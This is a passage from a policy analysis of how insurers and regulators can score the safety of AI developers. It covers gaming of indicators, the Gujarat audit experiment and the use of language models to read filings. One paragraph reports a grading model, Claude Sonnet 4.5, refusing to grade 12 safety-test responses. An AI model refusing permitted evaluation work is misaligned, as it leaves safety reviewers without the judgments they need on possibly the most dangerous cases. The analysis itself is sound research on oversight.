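An invented example shows how this weakens an indicator. Of 100 companies, 30 have a 10% chance of a breach each year and 70 have a 2% chance. If only the 30 mention the risk, a company that mentions it is five times as likely to have a breach as one that doesn't. Now suppose lawyers persuade 60 of the safer companies to mention it too, with no change in any company's security. The 90 companies that mention the risk now have an average chance of 4.7%, only 2.3 times that of the remaining 10. Those 10 would average one breach every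 five years between them, so the difference would be very hard to detect in a study.

The length of companies' warnings was also related to later incidents, but companies would presumably write shorter warnings if insurers charged more for longer ones.

Warnings about AI may be following the same pattern. *Whose Risks Count?* reports that the share of S&P 500 companies naming AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. Of the 1,901 incidents it matched to filings, 45% belonged to a type of risk that the company had already disclosed. That figure is weak evidence that disclosures predict incidents, because it doesn't show how often companies disclosed a risk and then had no incident. Almost half of the valid matches also relied on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole, which any company could copy.

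### Improving the four indicators on paper

Companies could improve their scores on all four AI indicators without becoming any safer. The right-hand column of the table gives a measure that would be harder to manipulate.

| Indicator | How to improve it on paper | Harder to manipulate |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Create a committee that can block releases and appoint members who never will | How many releases the committee has delayed |
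| Release pace | Change a model without giving it a new version number, or call the release a preview | Days that outside testers had with the final version |
| Security spending | Count ordinary computer maintenance as security, or advertise jobs and leave them unfilled | Time taken to fix weaknesses that outsiders report |
| Staff turnover | Keep departing staff on the books as advisers, or pay bonuses to those who stay until the count | Which senior staff from January's list still do the same work in December |

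Companies can also game the measures on the right. A committee could delay a release by a day every quarter to build up a record. But these measures are harder to fake, and some of the ways to improve them would also improve safety. For example, a company can improve its score for repair times by repairing things faster, whereas giving a maintenance engineer a new job title doesn't make anyone safer.

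Once a score carries consequences, an underwriter should therefore prefer indicators that are likely to make a project safer, because companies change their behavior in response to premiums. The requirement is less strict when deciding whether to carry an umbrella, since a forecast doesn't affect the weather.

Manipulation also harms some uses of indicators more than others. An engineer who looks up four facts before accepting a job doesn't affect what companies report, but if every large insurer used the same four facts, companies would soon employ people to manage how those facts look.

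### Auditors chosen by the factories they audit

Companies can manipulate detailed assessments too, especially if they choose the assessor. The best experiment on this comes from pollution control. In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat ordered factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure its air and water pollution.

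As safeguards, the system's rules limited each audit team to 15 factories a year and each audit firm to three consecutive years with the same factory, and an auditor could lose its license for a false report. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's regulator to test a different system at 473 factories. They randomly chose about half of the factories for the new system and left the rest under the old one for two years. Under the new system, auditors were randomly assigned to factories and paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a common fund.

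Staff from engineering colleges also made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, typically about ten days later. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these rechecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers had the same colleges also recheck factories under the old system, without telling the auditors in advance. For airborne particles, the old system's auditors reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, while the rechecks found 59% above it. The table gives the share of readings just below the limit (75% to 100% of it).

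| | Auditors' readings | Rechecks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Auditors under the old system had apparently invented readings low enough to pass but not so low that they looked suspicious. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80% across all the pollutants. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported more pollution at the factories in the new one, which suggests that the incentives made the difference.

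Factories in the new system also reduced their pollution, which was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other factories about six months after the last audits. The reduction was largest at the dirtiest factories, which the regulator punished most severely.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They have some evidence from outside the random comparison that the accuracy bonus helped by itself. They also argue that the reforms depend on each other. Without rechecks, for example, a factory could still bribe an auditor it hadn't chosen.

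From 2028, large AI developers in Illinois will choose and pay their own auditors, as factories did under Gujarat's old system. Illinois's ban on other financial ties between developers and auditors is worthwhile, but Gujarat's safeguards also looked strict. AI auditors may be more careful because more people will read their work and they would lose other clients after a scandal. But many findings about an AI company, such as how seriously its managers take a warning, leave more room for a generous interpretation than a pollution reading, which another team can check ten days later.

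Working without payment doesn't completely remove the problem. The assessors now working inside OpenAI and Anthropic still depend on those companies for access, and they may worry that they won't be invited back if they publish a harsh report.

### Making manipulation harder

Random assignment is perhaps the hardest of the Gujarat reforms to apply to AI. Few organizations can assess a frontier company, and some are good at testing models, others at reviewing procedures. A regulator could keep a list of qualified assessors for each subject and draw one at random for each company. Companies could pay into a common fund in proportion to their revenue, so that no assessor's income depended on a particular client.

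Rechecking whole companies would work poorly with only nine of them. If each had a 20% chance of a recheck every year, a company would have a 33% chance of going five years without one. A second team could instead check a sample of findings from every assessment. If an assessor falsified 5 of 25 findings, rechecking 5 at random would expose at least one false finding 71% of the time. The assessor would have to keep the evidence, and the company would have to let the second team see it.

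Random selection is also useful in the screening stage. If the insurer always assesses the 30 companies with the worst scores, a company that gets its score just past the cutoff knows it won't be assessed. The insurer could instead assess the 25 worst and pick 5 of the other 75 at random. With the screen that flags 7 of the 10 dangerous projects, this would find about 4.9 dangerous projects instead of 5.6, assuming the flagged projects are all equally likely to be dangerous. But every company would have some chance of being assessed, and the insurer could learn how many dangerous projects its screen misses.

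Another remedy is to keep the weights secret so that companies don't know which indicators to manipulate. The *AI Safety Index* in effect does this already, since the institute doesn't publish its reviewers' weights. But this may protect less than it seems to. Dawes found that different sets of weights usually produce similar rankings, so a company can raise its score without knowing the weights by improving whichever published indicators are easiest to change. Keeping some of the indicators secret would be more effective.

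If the scoring rule is secret, a company can't understand its score well enough to challenge it, and outsiders can't check whether the scorer was fair. As a compromise, the scorer could deposit the full rule with a third party in January and publish it in December. Companies couldn't tailor their conduct to it during the year, and everyone could later confirm that the scorer hadn't changed it. This works for only one year unless the scorer replaces some of the indicators each time.

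### Language models as cheap readers

Much of the cost of a detailed assessment comes from reading. Language models can process long documents in minutes, so an underwriter could use them to get some of the content of an assessment for the price of a simple indicator. The results are more trustworthy for some tasks than for others.

Language models do best when they label specific passages. *Whose Risks Count?* used them to identify the AI risks in 18,229 filings from 328 organizations. One person spending an hour on each filing would have needed about nine years. A human coder labeled 100 passages without seeing the model's answers, and agreement between the coder and the model was 0.89 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect).

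*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) used two language models to grade AI systems' responses in safety tests. The models agreed with human raters about as well as the humans agreed with each other. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused to grade 12 of the sampled responses. This is a practical problem for safety work because the responses a model refuses to grade may be the most dangerous ones.

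Judgments that depend on context are less reliable. The MIT AI Risk Initiative had two experts and eight models rate the same ten incidents. On severity, several models matched the experts' final view at least as well as the experts had matched each other, but the experts had agreed only weakly (0.31). Four of the eight models did worse than chance at assigning the EU AI Act's risk levels. After the researchers clarified the instructions, the best model matched the experts on every task. However, they wrote and tested the clarifications using the same ten incidents, so the improvement may not carry over to new ones.

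*Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani, 2026) reports the least favorable result. Five models scored the similarity of AI safety policy documents on 15 subjects, using a scale from 0 to 5. Three experts mostly gave similar scores to each other, but the models' scores differed from theirs by 1 to 2 points on average. Two points is the difference between broad and limited consistency. Scores also varied substantially between models. None of the five was among the strongest models available, so these results may underestimate what current models can do.

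These results suggest having models record separate features, which Einhorn's doctors did well, and leaving the overall rating to a formula. A model could check whether a company's safety framework sets a measurable danger threshold, names the person who can stop a release, and gives a deadline for fixing problems. An equal-weight rule could then combine the answers. Nobody has yet tested whether such scores predict incidents. Close agreement between models and human readers doesn't help if the readers' judgments don't predict incidents.

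If an insurer can cheaply score safety frameworks with a model, a company can cheaply run the same model on drafts of its framework and rewrite them until the score is high, without changing what its staff do. This is harder to do with a human reviewer who reads one framework a year. If every insurer uses the same model, they will all make the same mistakes, and a company that finds a phrase the model overrates will get a higher score from all of them. Insurers can reduce this risk by using several models from different developers, which would also avoid having a company graded by its own model.

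Language models remove most of the extra work that detailed assessments take compared with simple indicators, if the assessments are based on public documents. An underwriter could have a model fill in most of the 37 indicators of the *AI Safety Index* every month, with a person checking a sample. For assessments inside a company, models remove only part of the extra work. METR's first assessment at Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks. If 10 of those were spent reading and a model could save 9 of them, the assessment would still take about 19, because someone has to negotiate access, interview staff and argue about redactions.

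A saving of a third would still change the two-stage calculation. With the screen that flags 7 of the 10 dangerous projects, the cost of finding each dangerous project among the 70 unflagged ones would fall from $5.8 million to about $3.9 million. An insurer that loses $5 million on each missed project would then have reason to assess all 100. A model that reads quickly is less help with the thousands of small firms, because a business such as a dental practice with an AI receptionist is unlikely to have written a safety framework for the model to read.
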